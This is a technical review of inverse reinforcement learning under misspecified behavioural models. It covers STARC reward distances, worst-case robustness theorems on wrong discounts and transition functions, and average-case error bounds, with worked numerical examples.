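# Reward inference with a restricted set of plausible rewards: from worst-case failure to high-probability guarantees

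## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what counts as a close guess

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. It expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent can take. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour. Engineers use it for tasks whose goal is hard to write down. An expert demonstrates the task, an algorithm infers a reward function from the demonstrations, and a machine then learns to maximise that reward.

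*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between inferring a reward to make a machine copy the expert and inferring one to learn what a person actually prefers. The reward can be wrong in the first case, as long as the copy is good, but it must be right in the second because the reward is what we want to know.

Inferring a reward from behaviour always requires a model of how wants turn into actions, and for people that model is always somewhat wrong. Theorems show that if the learner considers all possible rewards, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. It is less clear what happens when the learner considers only plausible rewards. Stating that question precisely requires some notation and a definition of "badly wrong".

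### The setting

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and J(π) is the average return of π. A reward function therefore ranks all policies by J, and a policy with the highest J is optimal.

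A traveller starts in state s0 and wants to reach s2, where the journey ends. Going directly gives a reward of 5. Going through s1 gives 2 for the first leg and 4 for the second. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it is better than the direct route. With γ = 0.7, it is worth only 4.8, so the direct route is better.

### Behavioural models

IRL reverses this calculation by inferring the reward from the policy. To do this, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a model f, while the agent's behaviour is actually produced by a process g. If the agent's true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and returns a learned reward R_h for which f(R_h) equals that policy. The model is misspecified if f and g differ. The learner here sees the whole policy, as it would with unlimited data, so any error comes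 from the model or from ambiguity in the behaviour.

Most IRL algorithms use one of three models. The simplest is optimality: the agent follows an optimal policy. The second, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The agent then chooses a with probability

P(π(s) = a) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s, a')),

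where the sum runs over all available actions and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. With β = 1 the traveller takes the detour about 65 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 about 95 per cent. The same assumption is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. There, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), practitioners usually treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy the feedback is.

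The third model is maximal causal entropy. Here the agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ],

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α is the weight on it. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as though it will make no mistakes later. An agent of the causal-entropy kind takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a direct train against a slightly faster route with several changes: a person who might miss a connection may sensibly take the direct train.

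None of the three fits people well. All of them discount exponentially, by the same factor at each step, while a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. They are also neutral about risk, which people often are not, and they assume that the agent plans over the entire future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested that last assumption on 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. It used a model whose planning depth is limited and varies with the situation. On episodes held out from training, this model raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7% in the crossing task and from 62.9% to 71.8% in the driving task. These gains show a sizeable misfit between the standard model and people's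 behaviour, but they don't measure error in the inferred reward. The reward that the richer model inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method.

Other mismatches are harder to compensate for. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a test on generated data, in which a decision-maker with limited attention had to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars. The IRL learner was given the true reward and could tune an extra reward, the noise level and the discount, but the policy it fitted still deviated substantially from the original. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that the data may also omit observations that the decision-maker acted on, in healthcare for instance. A near-optimal decision then looks like a mistake, and the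 inferred reward may be misleading.

Better models reduce these errors, but a complete model would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward does not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that when a learner favours the simplest joint explanation, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the preferences wrong.

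### When two rewards amount to the same thing

Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity. If the learner sees the traveller take the detour 65 per cent of the time and rightly assumes β = 1, it can deduce that the detour is worth 0.6 more than the direct route. It cannot recover the numbers 5, 2 and 4, because many other rewards give the same difference.

One source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Let Φ be 10 at s1 and 0 elsewhere. The first leg of the detour now gives 2 + 9 = 11 and the second gives 4 − 10 = −6, so the detour is still worth 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. Shaping moves reward earlier or later along a path, and the changes cancel once discounted.

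Another source is S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected value the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 3 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 100 in one and −94 in the other. Redistribution can also change the reward in any way for transitions that never happen.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other.

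If the learner has the right model of the behaviour, Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy behaviour each determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. The learned reward then ranks policies as the true one does, at least in the environment where the learning took place. Optimal behaviour is less informative because it shows which policies are best but generally not how the others rank.

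### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the model is wrong, the learned reward will usually not match the true ranking exactly, so we need a way to measure how far off it is. Euclidean distance is a poor measure because it does not reflect how rewards rank policies. If the traveller's reward is the list R = (5, 2, 4), then R and 1000R are about 6,700 apart, yet they rank every policy identically. In contrast, 0.001R and −0.001R are only about 0.013 apart, yet one ranks the detour higher and the other ranks the direct route higher. In general, εR and −εR rank policies in opposite order unless R ranks them all equal, and shrinking the scaling factor ε brings the two rewards arbitrarily close together.

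*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that avoid this by standardising rewards before comparing them. The version most relevant here has three steps.

1. Remove shaping and S'-redistribution. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by these two operations, exactly one has the smallest Euclidean norm. Call it c(R).
2. Remove scale. Divide c(R) by its norm to get s(R), a vector of length 1. If c(R) is zero, leave it at zero. That happens only when R is trivial, meaning that all policies are equally good under it.
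3. Halve the difference: d(R1, R2) = ½ ‖s(R1) − s(R2)‖.

For two non-trivial rewards, the distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their standardised forms. It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. If only one reward is trivial, the distance is 0.5, because the trivial reward's standardised form is zero and the other's has length 1. Skalse and Abate also describe orthogonal rewards as about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71. Two rewards picked at random in a large environment are nearly orthogonal, so a random guess would be about 0.71 from the true reward.

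The second step, normalisation, discards the norm of c(R), which measures the stakes, the size of the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies. A reward with tiny stakes is near-trivial and barely distinguishes one policy from another, but after normalisation it counts as much as any other.

What recommends the distance is its link to regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose R1 is the true reward and R2 the learned one, and someone moves from policy π1 to a policy π2 that R2 ranks at least as high, so that J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). Then

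J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

The left side is the loss under the true reward. The bracketed term is the gap between the best and the worst that any policy can do under that reward. U is a positive constant that does not depend on the two rewards or the two policies. The bound holds for any such pair of policies, including when π1 is optimal for R1 and π2 is optimal for R2. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound: for any two rewards, some pair of policies has a loss of at least a fixed multiple of the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties agrees with it up to constant factors.

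The bound guarantees only that some U exists, so a distance of 0.1 does not ensure a loss of at most 10 per cent of the range. It also holds only for the transition function and discount used to compute the distance, because shaping depends on γ and S'-redistribution depends on τ.

In practice the distance tracks regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.856 between regret and one STARC distance. The correlations for EPIC and DARD, two earlier measures that do not remove S'-redistribution, were 0.778 and 0.782. The distance was harder to estimate accurately from samples in a continuous environment. In Reacher, a simulated task of reaching for a target, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The maximum there is 2 because this version of the distance omits the halving.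 The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

### When a model is robust

A distance between rewards makes it possible to define when a wrong model is good enough. The 2023 paper on misspecification counted a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it did not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead sets a threshold ε on the distance between the two rewards. Its definition is relative to a set of plausible rewards, R̂, which is assumed to contain both the true reward and the one the learner returns. R̂ can be limited to rewards that depend on the state, for example, or to sparse rewards. If it contains every reward, the problem is unrestricted.

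The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g on R̂ if four conditions hold:

1. For all R1 and R2 in R̂, if f(R1) = g(R2), then d(R1, R2) ≤ ε. Every plausible reward that explains the observed behaviour lies within ε of the one that produced it.
2. For all R1 and R2 in R̂, if f(R1) = f(R2), then d(R1, R2) ≤ ε. The learner would also come within ε if its model were correct.
3. Im(g) ⊆ Im(f) on R̂. Any policy that g produces from a plausible reward, f can produce from a plausible reward as well.
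4. f ≠ g on R̂. The two models give different policies for at least one plausible reward, since otherwise there is no misspecification to be robust to.

The first condition is the main requirement, and the second ensures that it doesn't hold by luck. Suppose f maps two very different rewards to the same policy, and g happens never to produce that policy. The first condition can then hold merely because the learner never sees the policy that would leave it unable to tell those rewards apart. When ε is small enough, the optimality model fails the second condition on the full set of rewards in all but the smallest environments, because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently. The third condition ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. For example, a learner whose model allows only deterministic policies has no defined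 response to a random one.

This standard is demanding because the first two conditions cover every pair of rewards in the plausible set R̂. A single pair with f(R1) = g(R2) and d(R1, R2) > ε rules out robustness, however well the model does on all other pairs and however unlikely anyone is to hold either reward. Robustness therefore depends heavily on the choice of R̂. A smaller set contains fewer pairs that could violate these conditions, but it can also exclude the only reward that explains some policy under f, which violates the third condition.

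ε-robustness is a worst-case guarantee: it covers every true reward in the plausible set, likely or not. A high-probability guarantee supposes that the true reward comes from a known prior distribution, and puts the learned reward within ε of it with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the prior probability that the true reward lies outside the plausible set. An average guarantee bounds only the expected distance under the prior, so that many accurate inferences can make up for a few terrible ones.

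## The view that small modelling errors ruin the inference

Skalse and Abate made the main case for this view in three papers. In 2023 they worked out which errors the standard behavioural models tolerate if the learned reward has to match the true one exactly. In 2024 they required only that the two rewards be close, and found that some errors can still ruin the inference, however small they are. These include changes in the observed behaviour and errors in the discount or the transition function.

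### What the standard models tolerate

The 2023 paper uses two standards of exactness. The strict one requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the loose one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate proved that the optimality model tolerates no error by either standard. It fails the strict standard even when it is correct, because there are only finitely many sets of optimal actions but uncountably many rankings of policies. In the version of the model where the agent uses every optimal action, the learner assumes that the actions it sees are exactly the optimal ones. Any departure from the model therefore changes the inferred set of optimal actions and fails the loose standard. For example, if the traveller prefers the detour but sometimes takes the direct route by mistake, the learner concludes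 that the two routes are equally good.

Boltzmann rationality does much better by the loose standard. The learner finds the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. Whether the traveller takes the detour 51 or 99 per cent of the time, the learner will correctly infer that the detour is better, though it will misjudge by how much. The demonstrator can also be careful in some states and careless in others. The condition excludes people who usually act against their own preferences, such as a smoker who wants to stop but lights up most of the time.

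By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the reward, and doubling the reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. β may differ between rewards, but it has to be the same in every state. The causal-entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight α. By the loose standard, its tolerance lies between those of the other two models, and Skalse and Abate found no simple description of what it tolerates. A causal-entropy agent allows for its own later randomness, so the action it takes most often need not be the optimal one.

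All of these results follow from one rule, which Skalse and Abate extended to distances in 2024. Suppose that f, when correct, determines the ranking of policies, as the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models do. Then f is ε-robust to g exactly when the demonstrator behaves as f would predict for a slightly different reward t(R), which is never more than ε from R. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking, the two rewards can differ by at most

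‖R − t(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε).

This formula comes from the long 2024 paper, where Skalse and Abate corrected an earlier version that omitted the halving in the STARC distance. ‖c(R)‖ is the stakes of the reward. For ε = 0.1, the demonstrator may act on a reward that differs from their own by about 20 per cent of its stakes. A near-trivial reward has stakes close to zero, so the permitted difference is also close to zero.

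### Small changes in the observed behaviour

Many modelling errors might change the demonstrator's policy only slightly. A model g is a ρ-perturbation of a model f if, for every plausible reward, the two models give policies at most ρ apart, for instance in Euclidean distance. Sampling error has a similar effect, because a learner with finite data can only estimate the policy, and the estimate will be slightly off even if the model is right.

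Skalse and Abate proved that f is ε-robust to all ρ-perturbations that it can explain if and only if rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than ρ apart. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that R1 and R2 are more than ε apart, but f gives them policies within ρ of each other. Let g swap the policies of these two rewards and agree with f on all others. Then g is a ρ-perturbation of f, but when the true reward is R2, the learner observes f(R1) and may return R1. Conversely, suppose that the condition holds and that g is any ρ-perturbation that f can explain. If the learner returns R1 when the true reward is R2, then f(R1) = g(R2), which is within ρ of f(R2), so R1 and R2 are at most ε apart.

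The next theorem shows that, on the full set of rewards, no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any ρ above 0. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. The optimality model is not continuous, since a tiny change in reward can switch the best action, but it already fails for small ε.

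The cause is the scale of the reward. As a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward shrinks towards zero, its choices approach pure chance, whatever the original reward was. The policies for 0.001R and −0.001R are therefore almost the same, although the two rewards rank policies in opposite order. A different formula would not avoid this, because Skalse and Abate proved in their long paper that a continuous model that ignored scale altogether would have to give the same policy for every reward. The sensitivity to scale that makes these models robust to a wrong β therefore also makes them fail here.

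Skalse and Abate proved that the problem remains even if we rule out rewards close to zero as unrealistic and require every plausible reward to have a minimum norm, or a norm of exactly 1. If the plausible set contains all rewards of some fixed norm, it still contains pairs with opposite rankings and almost identical policies. Adding a tiny non-trivial reward to a large trivial one, and subtracting it from the same one, gives such a pair. The trivial part supplies the norm but has no effect on the choice between policies.

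In the traveller example from the previous section, a reward is a list of three numbers, for the direct route, the first leg of the detour and the second leg. With γ = 0.9, the reward (9, 0, 10) is trivial, because the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the direct route. The list (−1, 1, 0.9) is orthogonal to every trivial reward. Adding 0.01 times this list to (9, 0, 10) gives (8.99, 0.01, 10.009), and subtracting it gives (9.01, −0.01, 9.991). Both rewards have a norm of about 13.5. The first makes the detour better than the direct route by 0.028 and the second makes it worse by the same amount, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

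With β = 1, however, the traveller takes the detour 50.7 per cent of the time in one case and 49.3 per cent in the other. Even with the right model and a record of 5,000 trips, a learner would pick the wrong route about one time in six. Using 0.001 instead of 0.01 would make the difference between the policies ten times smaller.

The norm is a poor guide to the stakes even for less artificial rewards. The traveller's original reward, (5, 2, 4), has a norm of 6.7 but stakes of only 0.36. To exclude these pairs, a restriction would have to set a minimum on the stakes instead.

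The theorem guarantees only that, for any given size, some perturbation of that size is harmful. A slightly wrong β, for example, is a small perturbation that does no harm. Whether real errors in behavioural models are harmful is an empirical question. Sampling error, at least, can be either harmful or harmless.

### A slightly wrong discount

The 2023 paper also proved that a learner with the wrong discount or the wrong transition function cannot be sure of finding even the right optimal policies. But Skalse and Abate added that the learned reward would presumably be similar to the true one if the assumed values were close to the real ones. A year later they examined this claim using the STARC distance and found it false in the worst case.

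Suppose the learner assumes a discount γ1 while the demonstrator uses a different discount γ2, in an environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate proved that a model that is insensitive to potential shaping is then not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close γ1 and γ2 are, and whichever discount is used to compute the distance between rewards.

The example is an environment with three states, like the traveller's. For any reward, adding γ1x to the first leg of the detour and subtracting x from the second is potential shaping at γ1, so an agent with that discount behaves as before. For an agent that discounts at γ2, the detour's value changes by (γ1 − γ2)x, which is −0.05x when γ1 = 0.90 and γ2 = 0.95. If the detour was better than the direct route by 1 at γ2, it becomes worse once x exceeds 20.

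The following table gives the numbers for x = 40, with a direct route worth 4.8.

| Reward | Direct route | First leg | Second leg | Detour at γ = 0.90 | Detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Shaped | 4.8 | 38 | −36 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

At 0.90 the two rewards are equivalent. At 0.95 the plain reward makes the detour better by 1 and the shaped reward makes it worse by 1.

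A more accurate discount does not remove the problem. If γ2 is 0.901, the detour loses only 0.001x, so x has to exceed 1,000 to overturn an advantage of 1. The first leg must then gain more than 900 and the second lose more than 1,000. The bad pairs become more extreme as the two discounts approach each other, but the full set of rewards includes arbitrarily extreme ones.

The same thing happens in larger environments. If the shaping function Φ is X at one state and 0 elsewhere, each visit to that state is worth an extra (γ1 − γ2)X to an agent that discounts at γ2, so the shaping acts as a bonus or penalty for visiting. If the agent has any control over how often it visits, a large enough X will make this effect outweigh the rest of the reward.

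These pairs arise even without near-trivial rewards, because a small error in the discount can cause a large error in predicted behaviour. With β = 1 and the shaped reward from the table, the traveller takes the detour 69 per cent of the time at a discount of 0.90 but only 27 per cent at 0.95. Any two different discounts, however close, lead to very different predicted behaviour under some reward.

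The result covers all three standard models. Skalse and Abate expect it to cover almost any model that discounts exponentially, so making a model more realistic in other ways would not help. They leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has a similar problem. The error is easy to make because estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, and researchers in reinforcement learning often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

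### A slightly wrong transition function

Skalse and Abate proved that a behavioural model that is insensitive to S'-redistribution cannot tolerate a wrong transition function τ either, again for any ε below 0.5. This holds even if the assumed and real transition functions differ for only one action in one state. The result should apply even more widely than the one about discounts, since there is no good reason to build a model that responds to S'-redistribution. Their long paper also proves that no behavioural model that computes its policy from Q* can guarantee exactly the right optimal policies when τ is wrong.

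Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the learner believes they are equally likely when the real chances are 51 and 49 per cent. If we add 50 to the reward for the first state and subtract 50 from the reward for the second, the expected reward the learner calculates stays the same, but the real expected reward rises by 1. If the real chances were 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, we would have to add and subtract 500 to get the same rise. As with the discount, a smaller error requires more extreme rewards to produce the same effect.

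Skalse and Abate also give an example with a larger error. An agent moves around a square grid, and when it leaves on one side it re-enters on the opposite side. In the normal version, each action moves the agent one step in the chosen direction. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

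One reward assigns 1 to any movement to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 to any movement to the left. Another assigns −1 to moving straight right and 2 to each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid the two rewards are equivalent, because the second averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 for a move to the right, the same as the first. On the normal grid, where diagonal moves never happen, they are opposites, because the first favours going right and the second favours going left. If the demonstrator is on the slippery grid, its behaviour doesn't reveal which of the two rewards it has.

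Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about human preferences from behaviour. They recommend that users of IRL examine learned rewards carefully, combine behaviour with other sources of data, and use optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward. Their own evidence is mathematical, but they also cite an empirical study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan. That study confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that reducing the misspecification can reduce the errors. The second finding is more encouraging than the theorems, which concern the worst case.

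### Which reward in a bad pair is odd

Each failure involves the true reward and the one that the learner returns, and several of the rewards above look strange. If the true reward is the strange one, the failure arises only for demonstrators with unusual preferences. If the learned reward is the strange one, the failure can arise for demonstrators with ordinary preferences, but a better rule for choosing among rewards might prevent it.

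Both rewards in the proof about small perturbations are odd because their stakes are tiny, and Skalse and Abate accept that assumptions about the true reward could rule out this counterexample. But distant rewards can also lead to similar policies when neither is near-trivial. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions worth 0, −10 and −1,000. With β = 1, it takes the second action about once in 22,000 choices and the third almost never. Swapping the values of the two bad actions changes the policy by less than 0.0001, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.86. Such preferences are not obviously odd, and someone who avoids two bad options gives an observer very little evidence about which is worse.

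When the discount is wrong, the answer depends on whose discount is used to compute the distance. The learner's discount is the relevant one if a machine will use it to maximise the learned reward. The demonstrator's is more appropriate if the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants, given how they weigh the future.

Suppose first that the learner has the wrong discount, assuming 0.95 when the demonstrator uses 0.90, and that the distance also uses 0.95. A traveller with the plain reward from the table and a traveller with the shaped reward then behave identically, because the detour is better by 0.8 for both. The learner must therefore conclude in both cases that the detour is better. At 0.95, this is correct if the true reward is the plain one and backwards if it is the shaped one. When the learner is wrong, the odd reward is the true one, since that traveller gains 38 on the first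 leg of the journey and loses 36 on the second.

This case is also where the figure of 0.5 comes from. Let P be a reward that consists only of shaping at the demonstrator's discount. A demonstrator with reward P is indifferent between all policies, and so is one with reward −P. At the learner's discount, however, P and −P are non-trivial and rank policies in opposite order, so they are at distance 1. Both lead to the same behaviour, and the learner returns some reward R_h. By the triangle inequality,

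d(P, R_h) + d(R_h, −P) ≥ d(P, −P) = 1,

so R_h is at least 0.5 from one of them. If the model is Boltzmann rationality, the distance is exactly 0.5. The learner sees an indifferent agent and returns a trivial reward, which is 0.5 from every non-trivial one.

The worst case is more serious when the demonstrator is not indifferent. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of P brings the true reward as close as we like to the direction of P or −P, without changing the behaviour. Any non-trivial learned reward is at least about 0.71 from one of these two directions, so in the worst case it is no better than a random guess.

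If the distance uses the demonstrator's discount, the roles are reversed, and the odd reward is the learner's rather than the true one. Suppose the demonstrator has the plain reward and discounts at 0.95, while the learner assumes 0.90. The detour is better by 1, so with β = 1 the traveller takes it 73 per cent of the time. The learner looks for a reward that makes the detour better by 1 at 0.90. The reward (4.6, 2, 4) does so, and it still favours the detour at 0.95. The reward (4.6, 38, −36) fits the behaviour equally well but favours the direct route at 0.95.

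This can happen with any demonstrator. Skalse and Abate proved that when the distance between rewards uses a different discount from the learner's, every set of rewards that the learner cannot tell apart has a diameter of 1. So whatever the true reward is, some reward fits the behaviour perfectly but lies about 0.71 or more from the true reward. Whether the learner returns such a reward depends on its inductive bias, which is its rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. If it returned −1 for the direct route and 0 for both legs of the detour, it would be right at every discount.

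The same is true on the grid. If the demonstrator is on the slippery grid and the distance uses the normal one, the failure requires a demonstrator who dislikes moving straight right but likes moving diagonally right. If the demonstrator is on the normal grid and the learner believes it is slippery, a demonstrator who likes going right is enough, provided that the learner explains the behaviour with the stranger reward from the first case. Both kinds of failure are possible when the distance uses a discount or transition function that differs from both the demonstrator's and the learner's, as it might if a machine later uses the reward somewhere else.

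Skalse and Abate argue that assumptions about the true reward alone would not change their results on γ and τ, because every set of indistinguishable rewards is too wide, not just a few unusual ones. The argument works when the distance between rewards uses the demonstrator's parameters, because strange rewards then fit the behaviour that an ordinary true reward produces. In that case, the assumption has to cover the rewards the learner may return. The argument goes too far when the distance uses the learner's parameters. The wide sets then consist of possible true rewards, many of which are strange. If the true reward is ordinary and has reasonable stakes, a Boltzmann learner whose discount is nearly right will return something close to it, so an assumption about the true reward can be enough.

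## The view that the failures come from contrived cases

Many of the failures in the previous section involve strange rewards, so they may be rare in practice. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) make the fullest case for this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which predates Skalse and Abate's theorems. The paper begins with a similar negative result, that an almost correct model can lead to a very wrong reward, but argues that this requires a demonstrator designed to mislead. It then proves a limit on the error under conditions that Hong and colleagues consider mild, and tests the prediction in simulations and with human players.

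### A demonstrator built to mislead

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a few parameters θ instead of a separate number for every transition. In a navigation task, θ might be the value of reaching the goal. The learner picks the parameters θ_h that make a finite set of observed actions most likely under its model. The error is the squared Euclidean distance between θ_h and the true parameters θ*.

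They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy. This is the average of log(p/q) over the demonstrator's actions, where p is the demonstrator's probability of the action and q is the model's. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows when the demonstrator often takes actions that have low probability under the model. If the demonstrator chooses each of two actions half the time and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

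The negative result covers continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Hong and colleagues proved that for any model, any data set and any positive divergence, however small, some demonstrator stays within that divergence of the model, in every state and for every reward, but has true parameters far from the ones the learner infers. Their proof supports an error of at least half the largest distance between any two parameters. The theorem states a stronger bound, that the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance, but this cannot hold if the learner's guess lies in the middle of the range.

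The proof constructs the demonstrator from the data set. For every reward except θ*, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts. For θ*, it follows the model except in a tiny interval around each observed action, where it raises the probability density to the highest level the model reaches. The intervals can be narrow enough to contain almost no probability, so the divergence stays tiny. The observed actions are now the most likely ones for a demonstrator with parameters θ*. The learner still infers θ_h, and since the construction works for any θ*, we can choose one far from θ_h.

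In the paper's example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range it prefers. The demonstrator has a θ close to 0 and so prefers low numbers, but it multiplies the density in a narrow interval around one high number by a billion. If the data set consists of that one number, the learner concludes that θ is close to 1. Suppose the number is 0.99 and the interval is 10⁻¹² wide. The demonstrator then picks from the interval only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.012.

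Hong and colleagues give two reasons why this failure is unlikely in practice. The demonstrator's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that end up in the data set, and those actions are not typical of the demonstrator. A random sample of the demonstrator's actions would almost always consist of ordinary choices and lead to roughly the right θ.

The failures Skalse and Abate describe do not depend on an unlucky sample, because their learner sees the whole policy. They also arise with finitely many actions, where Hong and colleagues' construction does not work because an unlikely action cannot become the most likely one without a noticeable change in the policy. Skalse and Abate's examples therefore need not be contrived, even if Hong and colleagues' demonstrator is.

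### When the error is limited

The positive result replaces the worst case with averages. It concerns the average error over the data sets that the demonstrator would produce. The divergence, D, now compares the two policies only for the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. If behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant c > 0, then

E[ ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D.

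Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, to bend downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. This must hold for every action in every state.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average of −log f(a | s; θ) over the demonstrator's actions, where f is the learner's model. The learner picks θ_h to minimise L. Since L has curvature of at least c, L(θ*) − L(θ_h) is at least (c/2)‖θ_h − θ*‖². This difference also equals D minus the divergence at θ_h. That divergence cannot be negative, so the difference is at most D. Therefore ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

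This argument needs only the learner's model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator is log-concave, and they list this assumption as a limitation. Dropping it helps because a learner can check in advance whether its own model is log-concave, but not whether a person's behavior is.

They explain the condition with a choice of ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate will never make them prefer vanilla. Suppose chocolate is worth θ, vanilla is worth 0, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If p is the probability of choosing chocolate, the curve bends at a rate of p(1 − p). When θ can range from −2 to 2, c is about 0.105 and the factor 2/c is 19. When θ can range from −5 to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the factor rises to 300. At θ = 5 the person picks chocolate 99.3 per cent of the time, so it is hard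 to tell from their choices how much more they like it. A useful bound therefore requires both stable preferences and behaviour that keeps responding as the reward changes.

Even stable preferences are not guaranteed. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. The same pattern can arise whenever one action keeps several options open. For example, one road might lead to both the mountains and the beach, and another to a city. People who love mountains and people who love beaches both take the first road, while people with milder tastes go to the city. Seeing someone take the first road supports two very different conclusions about what they want.

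The bound is also hard to use in practice because D compares the policies at the true parameters, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can measure only how well its model fits at θ_h, where a badly wrong model may fit perfectly, as happened with the traveller's discount. The theorem shows that refining the model lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error itself could rise for a while below that bound. It therefore doesn't establish Hong and colleagues' conclusion that refinement will steadily improve the reward. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

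### Wrong discounts and wrong beliefs about the environment

Two corollaries limit D for particular mistakes. In both, the demonstrator and the model choose actions in the causal-entropy way. If the learner assumes a discount γ1 and the demonstrator uses γ2, then

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max · |γ1 − γ2| / ((1 − γ1)(1 − γ2)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size a reward can have. If the demonstrator instead has wrong beliefs about the transition function, the bound is 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)². Here Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action.

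These bounds are very loose. With two actions, R_max = 1 and discounts of 0.95 and 0.90, the first gives

D ≤ 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 40.

A divergence of 40 would arise, for instance, if the demonstrator always took an action to which the model gives a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸. Even if c were 1, the bound would allow a squared error of 80, but the squared difference between two rewards between −1 and 1 is never more than 4, so the bound is uninformative. If one discount is 0.95, the other would have to be within about 0.00006 of it for the bound to fall to 0.1. The second bound is no better. If the demonstrator believes an action's two outcomes have chances of 51 and 49 per cent and the model assumes 50 and 50, then Δ = 0.02, and at a discount of 0.95 the bound is 32.

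The first corollary is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that the standard models tolerate no error in the discount. The theorem relies on rewards that grow more extreme as the two discounts get closer, whereas the corollary caps the size of rewards at R_max. If R_max has no limit, the corollary's bound is infinite however close the discounts are.
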